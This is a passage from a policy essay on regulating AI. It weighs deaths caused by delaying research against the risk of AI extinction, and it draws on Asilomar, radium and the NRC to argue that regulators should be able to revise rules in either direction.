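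*Delay can also lead to deaths.* At the first Asilomar conference, Francis Black thought a few deaths would be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. AI's supporters can make the same kind of argument with larger numbers. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If delaying AI research by a year also delayed, by a year, treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 600,000 in 8 billion, or about 1 in 13,000.

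That is easy to accept for someone who thinks human extinction from AI is a serious possibility, but not for someone who thinks it is nearly impossible. The calculation also assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If a more careless developer used the year to take the lead, people would lose the treatments and also face a greater danger.

*People later judged some of these rules excessive.* Grace concludes that the dangers discussed at Asilomar were close to non-existent, and the NRC now wants to drop ALARA. The opposite happened with radium, where early reassurances greatly understated the danger. Nobody can know in advance whether a new field is being too cautious or not cautious enough, so it matters how easily officials can change the rules later.

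Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. That is a reason to start early, but it also means a bad law would take a long time to repeal. A legislature could let an AI regulator revise its own rules, as NIH revised its rules on recombinant DNA, provided the regulator could tighten them as well as relax them.
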